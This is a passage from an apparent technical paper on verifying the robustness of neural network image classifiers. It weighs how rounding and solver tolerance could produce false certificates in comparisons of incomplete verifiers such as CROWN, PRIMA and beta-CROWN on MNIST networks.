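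Plausible errors would not overturn the large differences between incomplete verifiers. On the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNb for MNIST, interval bounds certify 85 of 100 images and CROWN certifies 7. At least 78 of the interval certificates would have to be false to close that gap, which is unlikely because 94% of the images withstand PGD and interval arithmetic is simple to program. Small differences are less certain. On ConvBig for MNIST, PRIMA certifies 775 images and β-CROWN certifies 773, so three false certificates could reverse their order.

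Rounding alone is unlikely to produce even three. It changes a verdict only if the computed margin is within the rounding error of zero. If the margins were spread evenly over a range of 10 and the error were 0.0001, rounding would affect about one image in 100,000. A search for the certified radius always ends where the margin is near zero, but a small error in the margin usually shifts the radius only slightly.

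Solver tolerance is a greater risk for LP and semidefinite verifiers. A solver stops at an approximate minimum, which can be slightly higher than the true minimum. The verifier can avoid this problem by recomputing the bound from the solver's multipliers, since any valid multipliers give a true lower bound, apart from rounding error.

Published figures can conflict. The BM-Full result is doubtful because it reports 106 certificates, more than the number of images that withstand an attack. If five of those certificates are false, BM-Full still leads the next-best verifier by 101 images to 82. More may be false, but we can't tell how many from these figures, because a false certificate for an image that withstands the attack would go unnoticed.

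Tests with known answers have not yet covered most of the comparisons behind these rankings. Troxell and colleagues tested complete verifiers. Their main set of tests could reveal only false claims of non-robustness, and it did not include PRIMA, SDP-CROWN, the LP program of Salman and colleagues, or residual networks. Running each incomplete verifier on networks with hidden counterexamples, at the sizes and radii used in the published comparisons, would check for false claims of robustness, which are the errors that matter most for certified accuracy.
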